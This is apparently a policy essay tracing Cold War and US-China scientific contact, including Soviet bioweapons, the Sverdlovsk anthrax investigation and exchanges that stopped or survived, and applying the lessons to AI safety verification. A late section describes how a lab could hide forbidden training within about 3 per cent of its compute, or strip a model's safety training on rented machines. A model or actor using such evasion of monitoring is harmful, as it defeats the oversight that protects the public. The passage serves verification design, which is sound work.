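*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the Soviet decision to start a new biological weapons programme to between 1969 and 1971, before the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The programme would use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier or resistant to antibiotics. A top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of institutes that did much of the work, though The Guardian (2001)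 dates its creation to 1973. Zilinskas considers the resulting programme by far the largest of its kind in the world.

The main scientific advocate of the Soviet biological weapons program was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970 and advised the Politburo. Soviet biology was far behind because Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, had dominated it until 1964. Ovchinnikov had many contacts in the West, and Zilinskas thinks he probably learned from them about the new methods of combining genes. He then seems to have told Soviet leaders that the Americans were likely to use these methods for weapons. In one possibly apocryphal account, he said the party would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Several former weapons scientists said that he wanted influence and research money more than he wanted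 weapons. If these accounts are right, he learned the methods from foreign scientists but did not adopt the norm against using them for weapons.

American openness did not convince Soviet visitors either. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, but he complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB went on telling Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans still had a programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the United States had encouraged this belief with a covert campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied it had a secret programme.

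By 1975 the ban would have passed two of the five tests for a durable shared norm, since both sides stated it and both states had ratified it. But only the United States practised it, and outsiders could not check compliance.

### What the Soviet delegation knew at Asilomar

In February 1975 about 140 researchers met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They had paused some of their experiments until the rules existed. A photograph held by the National Library of Medicine identifies the head of the Soviet delegation as Academician A. A. Bayov, usually spelled Baev.

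Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the "affable" Soviet delegates were involved in the secret weapons programme. Baev had reportedly joined Ovchinnikov in proposing it to the party's Central Committee in 1971. If so, he knew its purpose before he reached California. The evidence that the other delegates knew is weaker, because many people in the programme knew only their own part of it.

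Nobody at Asilomar discussed weapons, so the delegates did not have to lie. According to Cobb, weapons went undiscussed because the convention seemed to have dealt with them. In May 1975 the American organisers warned the US arms control agency that the technique could produce new biological weapons, and said that at the conference they had been more concerned about the risks to public health.

The Soviet delegates may have sincerely supported the safety rules, because staff in a weapons laboratory have as much reason to fear an escaped germ as staff in a vaccine laboratory. Agreement on preventing accidents is therefore poor evidence of agreement on weapons. American and Chinese researchers could likewise agree on how to keep AI systems under control while their governments build such systems for war.

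### The anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax. The authorities put up posters warning against uninspected meat, and seized and burned it at checkpoints on the roads from the south. The KGB confiscated the hospital records. By mid-May at least 66 people had died.

When Western newspapers reported the outbreak in early 1980, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence analysts suspected that spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the evidence.

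Meselson thought the meat story might be true, mainly because of the timing. As he recalled in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, textbooks gave anthrax an incubation period of five to seven days. A cloud of spores passes quickly, so everyone it infected should have fallen ill within about a week. But new cases had appeared for six weeks, and bad meat could sit in a refrigerator and infect people much later. An American physicist living in the city on an academic exchange had also noticed nothing unusual.

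The American analysts had the same difficulty with the timing. They supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from animals infected by the cloud (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). Meselson had another reason to distrust them. The same agencies had accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and investigations he was associated with helped show that the charge was unsubstantiated.

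Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners, and Meselson's requests to visit failed. In 1986 he met four doctors in Moscow who had dealt with the outbreak. Two of them came to the United States in April 1988 and gave formal presentations to American scientists and officials. They described 96 cases, 17 from skin contact and 79 from eating infected meat, and said that 64 of the 79 had died. Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

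Meselson's later accounts are milder than his Senate testimony as Wampler and Blanton describe it. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) write that the visitors had made a plausible case but that more evidence was needed. Meselson told Statecraft that he had been unsure, and that readers mistook his published summary of the Soviet claims for his own opinion.

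An explanation is plausible if the known facts do not rule it out, so people who control most of the facts can easily make a false story plausible. To test the meat story, Meselson needed to know where the victims had been just before they fell ill, which he could not learn from a lecture in Washington.

### The field investigation

Meselson finally took a team to the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and returned in August 1993. The team obtained a list of 68 people who had died, which the government had compiled from KGB records to compensate their families. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist and Meselson's wife, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead. She asked where each person had worked and spent those days. The team also read gravestones and used notes on 42 autopsies.

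They could establish where 66 patients, including some survivors, had lived and worked. During the day in the first week of April, 57 of them had probably been in a strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other nine lived in the strip. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

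Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip helped the team date the exposure, because they had attended army reserve classes inside it that began on Monday 2 April. Weather reports from the city's airport recorded a wind blowing along the strip for most of that day. The wind did not blow that way again before the first people fell ill, and it seldom did in the rest of April.

Old experiments on monkeys also resolved the timing problem. They had shown that anthrax spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks, so one cloud could cause illness more than a month later. Russian pathologists who had examined the dead in 1979 published evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores, which meant the official story was false.

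The investigation did not prove that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that could have come from permitted defensive research. American weapons experts thought pounds must have escaped, which would suggest production. Outsiders depended on people from inside the programme for evidence of the violation. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, the network's former deputy director, left for the United States in 1992 and, as he writes in *Biohazard*, gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation that year.

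### Not knowing, not being free to say, and deceiving

A foreign scientist who asks about a secret programme may hear the same denial from someone who knows nothing, someone who has to keep quiet and someone who wants to mislead. Each case calls for a different remedy, so a convener needs to work out which is most likely.

Ignorance was common because the Soviet authorities strictly compartmentalised the programme. In 1974 the defence ministry offered Pasechnik a laboratory with an unlimited budget, supposedly for basic research. According to The Guardian, he realised what it was for only after it was running. Meselson told Statecraft that a Soviet diplomat asked him for the coordinates of Compound 19, which the Soviet Union had to declare to the United Nations, because the defence ministry would not tell the foreign ministry. Inviting people closer to the work can help, as can asking participants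 how they would find out if their government were breaking the rule.

Other scientists knew but were not free to speak. Viktor Zhdanov was a hero to many foreign colleagues because he had prompted the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox. He also chaired the council that set the aims and methods of the Soviet weapons programme, according to *Return to Obolensk*, a chapter from Wendy Orent's book on plague. Igor Domaradskij, the council's deputy director, confirmed this to Orent and said the two of them had thought of their work as making "strains, not weapons". Zhdanov could not have told his foreign friends about the council without betraying state secrets, but he was also helping to design the programme he concealed. If a convener presses someone in this position for a public assurance, the scientist will either give a false one or be endangered. The convener can instead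 ask for technical help that does not require revealing secrets, and keep in touch in case the scientist becomes free to talk.

Deception is harder to prove, because a person who repeats a lie may believe it. Pyotr Burgasov, who was deputy health minister in 1979, helped write up the meat story for Western readers. He had earlier held a senior post in Soviet biological defence, so he had much more reason than an ordinary doctor to suspect Compound 19. Meselson thinks the laboratory's own staff started the lie to protect themselves from Moscow. If he is right, some officials who told the Americans the meat story had been deceived themselves.

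Olga Yampolskaya, one of the four doctors Meselson met in Moscow, had treated victims in intensive care. She later joined his investigation and signed the paper that disproved the meat story, so her presence at the 1986 talks is not evidence of bad faith. Better participants and safer conversations might have helped a colleague who was honest but uninformed or frightened. Only evidence that Soviet officials did not control could have exposed a determined liar.

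### How contact helped to expose the truth

Defenders of scientific contact can point out that Meselson got into Sverdlovsk through people he had met through such contact. In the 1980s the American and Soviet academies arranged for a Soviet delegation to see that Fort Detrick, the former American weapons centre, had stopped weapons work. Meselson looked after one of the visitors, Alexei Yablokov. Yablokov later became Yeltsin's adviser on the environment and health, and Yeltsin asked him to find out what had caused the outbreak.

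Yablokov told Meselson he could come if somebody in the city invited him. Meselson telephoned the American physicist who had lived there on the exchange. The physicist's former host, a Mr Gubanov, happened to be in the physicist's office, and he obtained an invitation from the local university. The 1994 paper thanks both Yablokov and the university's rector, which supports this part of Meselson's story.

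The same network had achieved little before the Soviet Union collapsed. A Soviet official whom Meselson met through Pugwash was willing to help, but withdrew after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Yeltsin had already publicly blamed the military in May 1992, just before the fieldwork began. The scientists added proof that did not depend on anyone's word, which was useful in 1998, when a Russian general again denied that the laboratory was responsible.

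The contact also did harm in 1988, when it gave a false account a respectable audience and a well-known scientist's support. On balance, the friendships were valuable once politics had changed, but they didn't provide useful warning. When journalists ask a scientist about a rival's explanation, the scientist can limit the damage by naming the evidence that would disprove it and saying whether the other side has let anyone see that evidence.

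### What an AI safety norm would need

In Sverdlovsk the best evidence came from records people made for other reasons, such as weather reports, gravestones and a pension list. Testing whether states follow an AI safety norm requires records like these, made at the time, hard to alter later and specific enough to contradict a false claim.

To check compliance with the rule against self-copying systems, inspectors would need test results for every powerful model, including unreleased ones, and proof that each result came from the model the laboratory named. They would also have to repeat some of the tests themselves. They would need evidence that the laboratory had not left any model off its list, which would be the hardest requirement to meet.

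Outsiders can observe some of this today, but much less than they would need.

| Part of AI development | What outsiders can observe | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, from satellite images | What the computers inside are doing |
| Advanced chips | Declared sales and exports | Smuggled chips, and who is renting computing power from whom |
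| Downloadable models | Almost any behaviour they care to test, on their own machines | Earlier versions, and often the training data |
| Models available only as a service | Answers to the questions they send | The model itself, and whether the company has changed it |
| Safety tests | Whatever the laboratory publishes | Failed tests that it keeps to itself |
| Unreleased and military models | Occasional leaks and official statements | Nearly everything else |

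A large data centre is easier to find than a secret germ laboratory, but finding it shows little about how it is used, because the chips that train a dangerous model can also run a translation service. Meselson believes that American satellites watched Compound 19 for years while nobody in Washington was sure what went on there.

Measuring a data centre's total activity would not be enough either. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips all year and secretly uses 10,000 of them for 100 days to train a forbidden model. The hidden work takes up this share of the year's computing:

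$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 100}{100{,}000 \times 365} \approx 0.027$$

An outsider would have to account for the other 97 per cent very precisely to notice a hidden project. Estimates of electricity use from satellite images are unlikely to be that accurate, and ordinary repairs could explain a gap of 3 per cent. Inspectors would need records from the chips, or from the software that assigns work to them, and a way to tell whether anyone had altered those records. Joint trials, like the Soviet-American seismic measurements, could show the smallest hidden project that inspectors would catch.

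Some violations would leave even less trace. Changing an existing model so that it ignores its safety training takes far less computing power than building a new one, and a small team could do it on rented machines. A norm against that will depend heavily on insiders willing to report it, as the exposure of Biopreparat depended on Pasechnik and Alibek. Insiders can speak more safely in the United States than in China, so a lack of reports is weaker evidence of good conduct in a Chinese laboratory than in an American one.

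## Keeping contact alive when relations break down

Inspection rules take years to negotiate, and rival governments seldom stay on good terms that long. Meselson's Pugwash acquaintance withdrew his help after the airliner was shot down in 1983, and nine years passed before Meselson reached Sverdlovsk. Four breaks in scientific contact since 1980 give some idea of which kinds of contact stop, which continue, and whether any shared norm survives the break.

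### The Sakharov suspension

In January 1980 the Soviet government exiled Andrei Sakharov, a physicist and the country's best-known dissident, to the city of Gorky. Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, called the move "an act of deliberate bad will", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US scientist says exile will hurt US-Soviet flow*. The next month the Academy's council voted 10 to 3 to suspend joint seminars, workshops and new projects with the Soviet Academy for six months. Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980) reports that the first event affected was a meeting on lasers in Arizona for 20 American and 15 Soviet scientists.

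The council left individual visits to each scientist's conscience, and they continued, though less often. The academies exchanged 167 person-months of visits a year in each direction in the mid-1970s, but only 50 by the early 1980s. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), the American academies' own history of the exchanges, attributes the fall to budget cuts at the agency that paid for them rather than to the quarrel over Sakharov.

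The Academy also exempted arms control from the suspension. In May 1980, three months after the suspension began, it set up a 16-member Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), whose members wanted to talk to Soviet scientists and advise both governments without much publicity. According to Soviet papers in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016), the Soviet Academy told the Communist Party's Central Committee that an American official saw such talks as one way to restore the meetings his side had broken off. The papers also show that on 16 December 1980 five Central Committee secretaries approved preliminary talks and required the Soviet Academy to submit its list of delegates and their instructions for the party's approval.

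Specialists from both academies met in June 1981 to explore the idea, began regular closed meetings in January 1982, and had held 30 by 2004. The talks started while Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan and Sakharov was exiled in Gorky, so a political break need not stop the contact that both governments find most useful.

The suspension was meant to last six months but lasted five years. In 1985 the council resumed broad cooperation, even though Sakharov remained in exile, because it had concluded that its links to the Soviet Academy were by then too weak to help persecuted scientists. In 1988 the Soviet Academy's president publicly admitted that his country's human rights record was unsatisfactory. The National Research Council considers this probably the American academy's most significant direct influence on the issue. But he made the admission under Gorbachev, at a joint press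 conference three years after cooperation resumed, so little of the credit belongs to the suspension itself. The cancelled seminars dealt with subjects such as lasers and psychology, so no safety norm was at stake.

### The end of the laboratory exchanges with China

American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories began a joint programme in 1994. It owed a lot to the friendship between the American physicist Ray Nix and the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia, who had worked in the same research group in Copenhagen in 1964. Nix went on to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and Yang later helped to arrange visits between its directors and China's weapons scientists. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls Yang's advice before a visit in 1994, when Hecker was director of Los Alamos. He could deal directly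 with the Chinese laboratory if he came as a scientist, but would have to go through a military commission in Beijing if he came as an official. Yang told him not to mix the two roles.

The American government did mix the two. It limited the programme mainly to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and guarding nuclear material, and officials from six agencies oversaw it. In *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, Prindle (1998) traces the programme to a State Department request, whereas Hecker gives more weight to a decade of contact between scientists. Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials and managers how to track and protect nuclear material.

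Within a year the programme had ended. A committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, concluded in a January 1999 report that China had stolen the designs of advanced American warheads. In March *The New York Times* reported suspicions of spying at Los Alamos. According to the Arms Control Association, the Chinese foreign ministry denied that China had ever stolen nuclear secrets. Congress and American agencies discouraged further contact, and Beijing broke off all dealings with the US Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

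An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying, and had more likely used it to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. But the panel did not recommend ending contact between the laboratories. It asked for a separate assessment to weigh the contact's value for safety against the risk to secrets. A paper from the Livermore weapons laboratory, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, states that elaborate controls had governed the exchanges from the start. Its authors had an interest in saying so, as does Hecker. Still, the finding that China stole secrets does not show that it stole them through this programme.

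By 2004 people on both sides wanted to restart the programme. General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of China's nuclear weapons research, insisted on a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the head of the American nuclear security agency, could get his government to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". A Chinese colleague told Hecker that Qian would not give way because the Chinese public had believed the Cox report too, and the pioneers of China's bomb felt that even friends and relatives now thought they had copied their life's work. Neither government changed its position, and the programme never resumed.

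### Nuclear security after the laboratories stopped talking

Other contact survived the Cox report. American and Chinese nuclear regulators kept working together on civilian power. China's weapons scientists still met American academics and CISAC, which has held talks with China since 1988, according to the National Academies. After Hecker moved to Stanford University in 2005, he could work with many of the people who were no longer allowed to deal with Los Alamos. Their workshops covered nuclear terrorism, which his Chinese colleagues called a foreign problem until several visits changed their minds. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. In 2016, a jointly planned training centre for nuclear security opened outside Beijing.

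The standard that a state should guard and account for its nuclear material is the best candidate here for a norm that outlived a break in relations. China's civilian nuclear industry appears to practise it, but the evidence on its military sites is less clear. Hecker writes in one place that Americans cannot be sure how much the weapons complex adopted, because they lost their direct connection to it, and in another that the cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. The first statement is easier to defend. China also has its own reasons to prevent theft of its plutonium, and civilian contact continued throughout, so nobody knows whether the practice would have lasted without those reasons or that contact.

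The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that China set up its export controls in the 1990s, under American pressure and with American technical help, to keep weapons technology from spreading. The system outlasted the cooperation, but China now uses it to threaten the United States with restrictions on rare earths. A convener would be wrong to assume that the norm survived because the institution did.

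The break did not isolate China's weapons scientists either. They had been working with Russian weapons laboratories since the early 1990s, and in 2020 the head of the Chinese laboratory described that cooperation as continuing. Hecker found few signs in Russian sources that the two sides discussed nuclear security or safety. China's weapons laboratory lost the foreign partner most eager to discuss those subjects when it broke with Los Alamos.

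### Fifteen years of nuclear dialogue

A US-China Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear strategy began in 2004 and usually alternated between Beijing and Hawaii. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, ran the American side for most of that time with money from the US Defense Department. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) is the fullest assessment of the dialogue. Santoro and Gromoll had both taken part in it, and the agency that funded it also sponsored their review.

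Participants needed three to five years to trust each other enough to depart from their prepared talking points. They spent about as long on vocabulary. Chinese participants, for example, objected to the word "deterrence" because it suggested blackmail to them. Officers from China's nuclear missile force stayed away at first, later sat silently along the wall, and eventually joined the table and presented papers. American arms sales to Taiwan prompted angry speeches but seldom delayed the talks much.

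The two governments wanted different things from the dialogue. Washington meant it to lead to official talks. Beijing declined, and later argued that the unofficial dialogue was so successful that official talks were unnecessary. The Americans warned that the dialogue could lose its support because of this refusal. China then failed to host the Beijing meeting planned for 2018, and no Chinese missile officers came to Hawaii in May 2019, perhaps because of American sanctions or trouble at the border. When China did not commit to a meeting in Beijing that autumn either, the American side suspended the series.

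Washington had a reasonable complaint, but its threat to withdraw was weak because Beijing could manage without the dialogue. The Americans ended up with neither official nor unofficial talks. A funder can avoid this by judging a dialogue on its own results, such as an agreed glossary or early warning of a policy change, and pressing for official talks separately.

The dialogue produced no norm that could have outlasted it. The two sides understood each other better, but did not agree on how to reduce the risk of nuclear conflict. Chinese participants had said that Beijing would keep its arsenal at a minimum level and would not seek parity with the United States. In 2021 researchers found more than 100 new missile silos under construction in western China. Hecker cites estimates of about 600 Chinese warheads and 5,200 American ones, so China is still far from parity, but its commitment to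 a minimum arsenal has become hard to believe. The participants may have believed what they said. One of them had complained that Beijing "was not listening to us".

In *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, Santoro (2022) doubts that anyone can establish the real impact of the US-China dialogue. He notes that close ties between American and Russian experts did not prevent or even limit the collapse in relations between their countries. The personal ties with China have proved more durable than the dialogue series. American and Chinese academics met in Beijing in the autumn of 2019, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) describes more recent unofficial US-China talks on nuclear issues.

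### CERN and Russia after 2022

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, first formalised cooperation with the Soviet Union in 1967, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024). That cooperation survived the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, but not the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In June 2022, CERN's governing council decided to end its agreements with Russia and Belarus, and CERN (2023) confirmed that relations with Russian institutions would cease on 30 November 2024. Meduza (2024) reports that staff at those institutions could use existing passes until then, but that CERN issued no new ones.

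About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the war, according to Physics Today, but the final break affected about 500, according to The Moscow Times (2024). Much of the difference arises because several hundred of the original 1,000 belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, an international organisation with 16 member countries and its own agreement with CERN. CERN's council kept that agreement, although joint seminars had stopped and each organisation had lost its observer status at the other. Restrictions from March 2022 still apply, according to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*.

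Russian citizens employed by institutions in other countries could also stay at CERN. One Russian physicist could therefore stay while another on the same experiment had to leave, depending on who employed them. CERN was not trying to build a safety norm, so its experience is a guide only to how contact survives. The restraint on nuclear explosions has so far survived the same breakdown in relations.

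### Limits on AI researchers

Many separate measures, rather than a single break, have made contact between American and Chinese AI researchers harder, and each government can point to the other's measures.

The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022 and prosecuted a number of academics over their links to China. Its effect on collaboration is hard to isolate. Browne (2026), in *‘Chinamaxxing’ isn’t enough. Superpowers need to talk in real life, too*, cites a survey that counted almost 20,000 ethnic Chinese scientists leaving the United States between 2010 and 2021, and links the departures to growing suspicion on campuses. But that count begins eight years before the initiative, when Chinese universities were already hiring. The 2019 peak in joint AI papers fits the timing better, but the pandemic began soon afterwards and could also explain the decline. A fairer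 test would compare American scientists who had Chinese co-authors before 2018 with similar scientists whose co-authors were in, say, Germany, to see whether the first group's joint work fell further.

The prosecutions have ended, but visiting Chinese academics still complain of extra questioning at American airports, even with valid visas. The short-lived NeurIPS ban of March 2026 and the bill introduced in Congress that May to restrict federally funded joint work give them further reason for caution.

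China's own limits are at least as severe. Browne reported in an April 2026 column that Chinese academics are generally allowed to spend only five days a year abroad. According to the same column, fewer than 2,000 Americans were studying at Chinese universities, down from around 15,000 a decade earlier. Far fewer young Americans can therefore read a Chinese safety paper or call a former classmate in Beijing. Surveillance and internet controls deter foreigners from living in China, and the pandemic lockdowns drove many families out.

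Commercial disputes add to the risk. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes the row that followed the release of Kimi K3, a powerful model from the Chinese company Moonshot. People in Washington argued over whether Chinese firms had "distilled" American models, meaning trained their own models on the American models' answers. Treasury Secretary Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards. Separately, a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

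Xiao, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University, writes that direct contact between Chinese and American researchers has become increasingly limited. Xiao says they need to be able to talk without worrying about their next visa, and asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before their official AI dialogue. The United States tightened its controls on advanced chips in November 2026, the month planned for that dialogue.

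A sudden scandal could do more damage than any of these measures. Hecker compares *Containment Breach*, a congressional report on Chinese access to research funded by the US Energy Department, to the Cox report. If investigators linked a case of model copying to someone who had attended a safety workshop, Congress might blame the workshop even if it had nothing to do with the theft.

### What the surviving channels had in common

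The cases contain contact that lasted and contact that stopped, sometimes under the same roof.

| Contact | Host | Subject | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet seminars | National academies | Many sciences | Stopped, 1980 to 1985 |
| US-Soviet security talks | The same academies | Arms control | Began in 1981 and continued |
| US-China laboratory programme | Government weapons laboratories | Mainly nuclear security | Stopped in 1999 |
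| Stanford's work with Chinese weapons scientists | University | Nuclear terrorism, North Korea | Continued after 2005 |
| US-China Track 1.5 dialogue | Research institutes, with Pentagon money | Nuclear strategy | Stopped in 2019 |
| CERN and Russian institutes | International laboratory | Particle physics | Stopped in 2024 |
| CERN and the Dubna institute | Two international organisations | Particle physics | Continued with restrictions |

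Seven cases are too few for a firm rule, and contact that ended quietly has probably left less of a record. The host seems to matter most. China's weapons scientists could meet Hecker as a Stanford professor when they could not work with the laboratory he used to run. A university or academy lets both governments say the contact is unofficial. It is also safer to have several hosts and separate agreements. If a convener puts a dialogue, a student exchange and a joint testing project under one contract, a dispute about computing equipment could end all three.

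Officials consented, sometimes only tacitly, wherever contact lasted. Soviet party secretaries voted for the arms control talks, and China's weapons scientists could hardly have attended workshops for years against their superiors' wishes. In July 2026 the NTI, an American foundation, held an unofficial US-China dialogue at the nuclear security centre outside Beijing, after political competition had derailed official work there (NTI, 2026). Its Chinese partners were an arms control association and the state body that runs the centre. American participants should assume that such partners report to their government, and may benefit from that reporting.

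The evidence that narrow topics help keep contact alive is weaker. The National Research Council reports that more than 25 reviews of US-Soviet scientific cooperation mostly agreed that the best projects had specific aims and partners of similar ability. But a project can work well and still be cancelled, and having one of the narrowest agendas did not protect the laboratory programme. A topic probably helps if each government can see its own gain in it and little risk to its secrets.

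None of the surviving contact in the table depended on a third-country venue, although such venues are popular with conveners and Xiao recommends them. If a Chinese researcher may spend five days a year abroad, a three-day workshop in Singapore with a day's travel each way uses up the whole allowance. When Beijing restricted travel after 2013, Hecker's group held its workshops at Stanford's centre at Peking University instead. Other conveners could also meet in the country whose researchers find it harder to travel, as long as visitors can attend safely, and use a third country when neither side can host. Video calls can temporarily replace meetings in person. The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue, a Track 1.5 forum, met online in July 2020, when US-China relations were at a low (Shingler, 2020, *The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue Convenes for the 28th Year*). It also included South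 Korea, Japan and Russia, so it did not depend on one pair of countries.

Including younger participants takes little effort and helps protect against losing contact later. Nix and Yang had been friends for thirty years when the laboratory programme began, and neither could have planned for that in Copenhagen. The Stanford workshops deliberately included students and junior analysts from both countries. It is too early to know whether they will be useful to each other, but a dialogue made up entirely of eminent professors will lose its members to retirement even if political tensions don't end it.

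### Preparing for the next break

Money for restarting contact should be in place before it is needed. In 1984, while its seminars with the Soviet Union were still suspended, the American academy received a ten-year grant of $3 million from the MacArthur Foundation. It received the whole sum at the outset, and investment income eventually raised the total to more than $5 million. According to the National Research Council, the academy could pay for new projects as soon as it decided to resume cooperation. The US-China dialogue had no such reserve, and it lost much of its funding as the Chinese participants became less senior. A funder of contact between AI scientists could reserve perhaps a fifth of a grant for restarting contact after a breakdown.

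Once the Cox report was out, no American administration would sign the statement General Qian demanded, that the cooperation had benefited both sides. Officials might have signed one in 1998. The partners in a joint AI safety project should therefore write a short account every year of what they did, which permissions they had and what each country gained, and ask an official on each side to countersign it. These accounts would not stop a hostile investigation, but they would give the project's defenders a written record so that they didn't have to rely on memory.

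Participants also need to agree on who may still write to whom, and about what, if the meetings stop. A warning about a dangerous fault in a widely used model should not have to wait for a new agreement. If an institution suspends contact in protest, it can set an expiry date and require a new vote, with reasons, for each extension. Under that rule, the council that voted for a six-month suspension in 1980 might still have chosen to suspend contact for five years, but it would have had to defend that choice ten times.

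## Grading what contact between AI scientists has produced

American and Chinese AI experts have held unofficial talks for seven years, and no political quarrel has yet stopped them for long. The talks have produced many statements. Applying the five tests to a few standards that scientists have recommended can help show whether the talks have also produced norms.

### The dialogues and their statements

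The oldest series is a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution in Washington and a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing started in October 2019. It deals mainly with military AI and meets in private. In 2024 the participants published an interim list of AI terms with definitions that both sides had agreed on. In the Brookings podcast recorded in Geneva in the summer of 2026, Edelman and his host, Ryan Hass, discussed the two countries' shared worries about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks.

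The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023.

The best-known series of meetings is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua dean and former president of the Chinese company Baidu, convened the first meeting in 2023. Each meeting has ended with a signed statement.

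| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of powerful models, outside audits, and a third of developers' research spending for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, and research on verification |
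| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety testing, red lines that others can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, 2026 | Joint prevention of cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The signatories are a fairly small group. IDAIS lists 25 people who signed in Beijing, and 18 of them signed again in Venice six months later. Eleven people, three of whom run the series or a partner organisation, signed all of the first three statements. A new statement from this group is therefore weak evidence that its ideas have spread.

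The companies' involvement is uneven. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed the Beijing statement, but IDAIS lists nobody there from an American developer. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, both signed in Venice.

The London statement turned to cyberattacks. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories, again including the four founders, warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and asked states to recognise this as a common threat. They mostly asked governments to defend themselves against third parties, which is easier for two rivals to accept than the earlier request in Beijing that laboratories and governments give something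 up.

Two other efforts bring scientists together. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, summarises what researchers know about AI risks but makes no policy recommendations. About 30 countries, including China, nominated experts to its advisory panel. The Singapore Consensus of 2025 set priorities for safety research. Both give the two sides common facts to argue from, but neither sets rules for laboratories.

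### The official talks

Governments started talking later than scientists did. American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The official talks then lapsed, and by the summer of 2026 Edelman and Hass were discussing the prospects for reviving them.

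The revival came through trade diplomacy. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of the countries' regular economic and trade consultations. A convener who followed Kubbig's advice and briefed only the Chinese foreign ministry might have missed the officials in charge.

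On 20 September Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes a system for flagging incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept.

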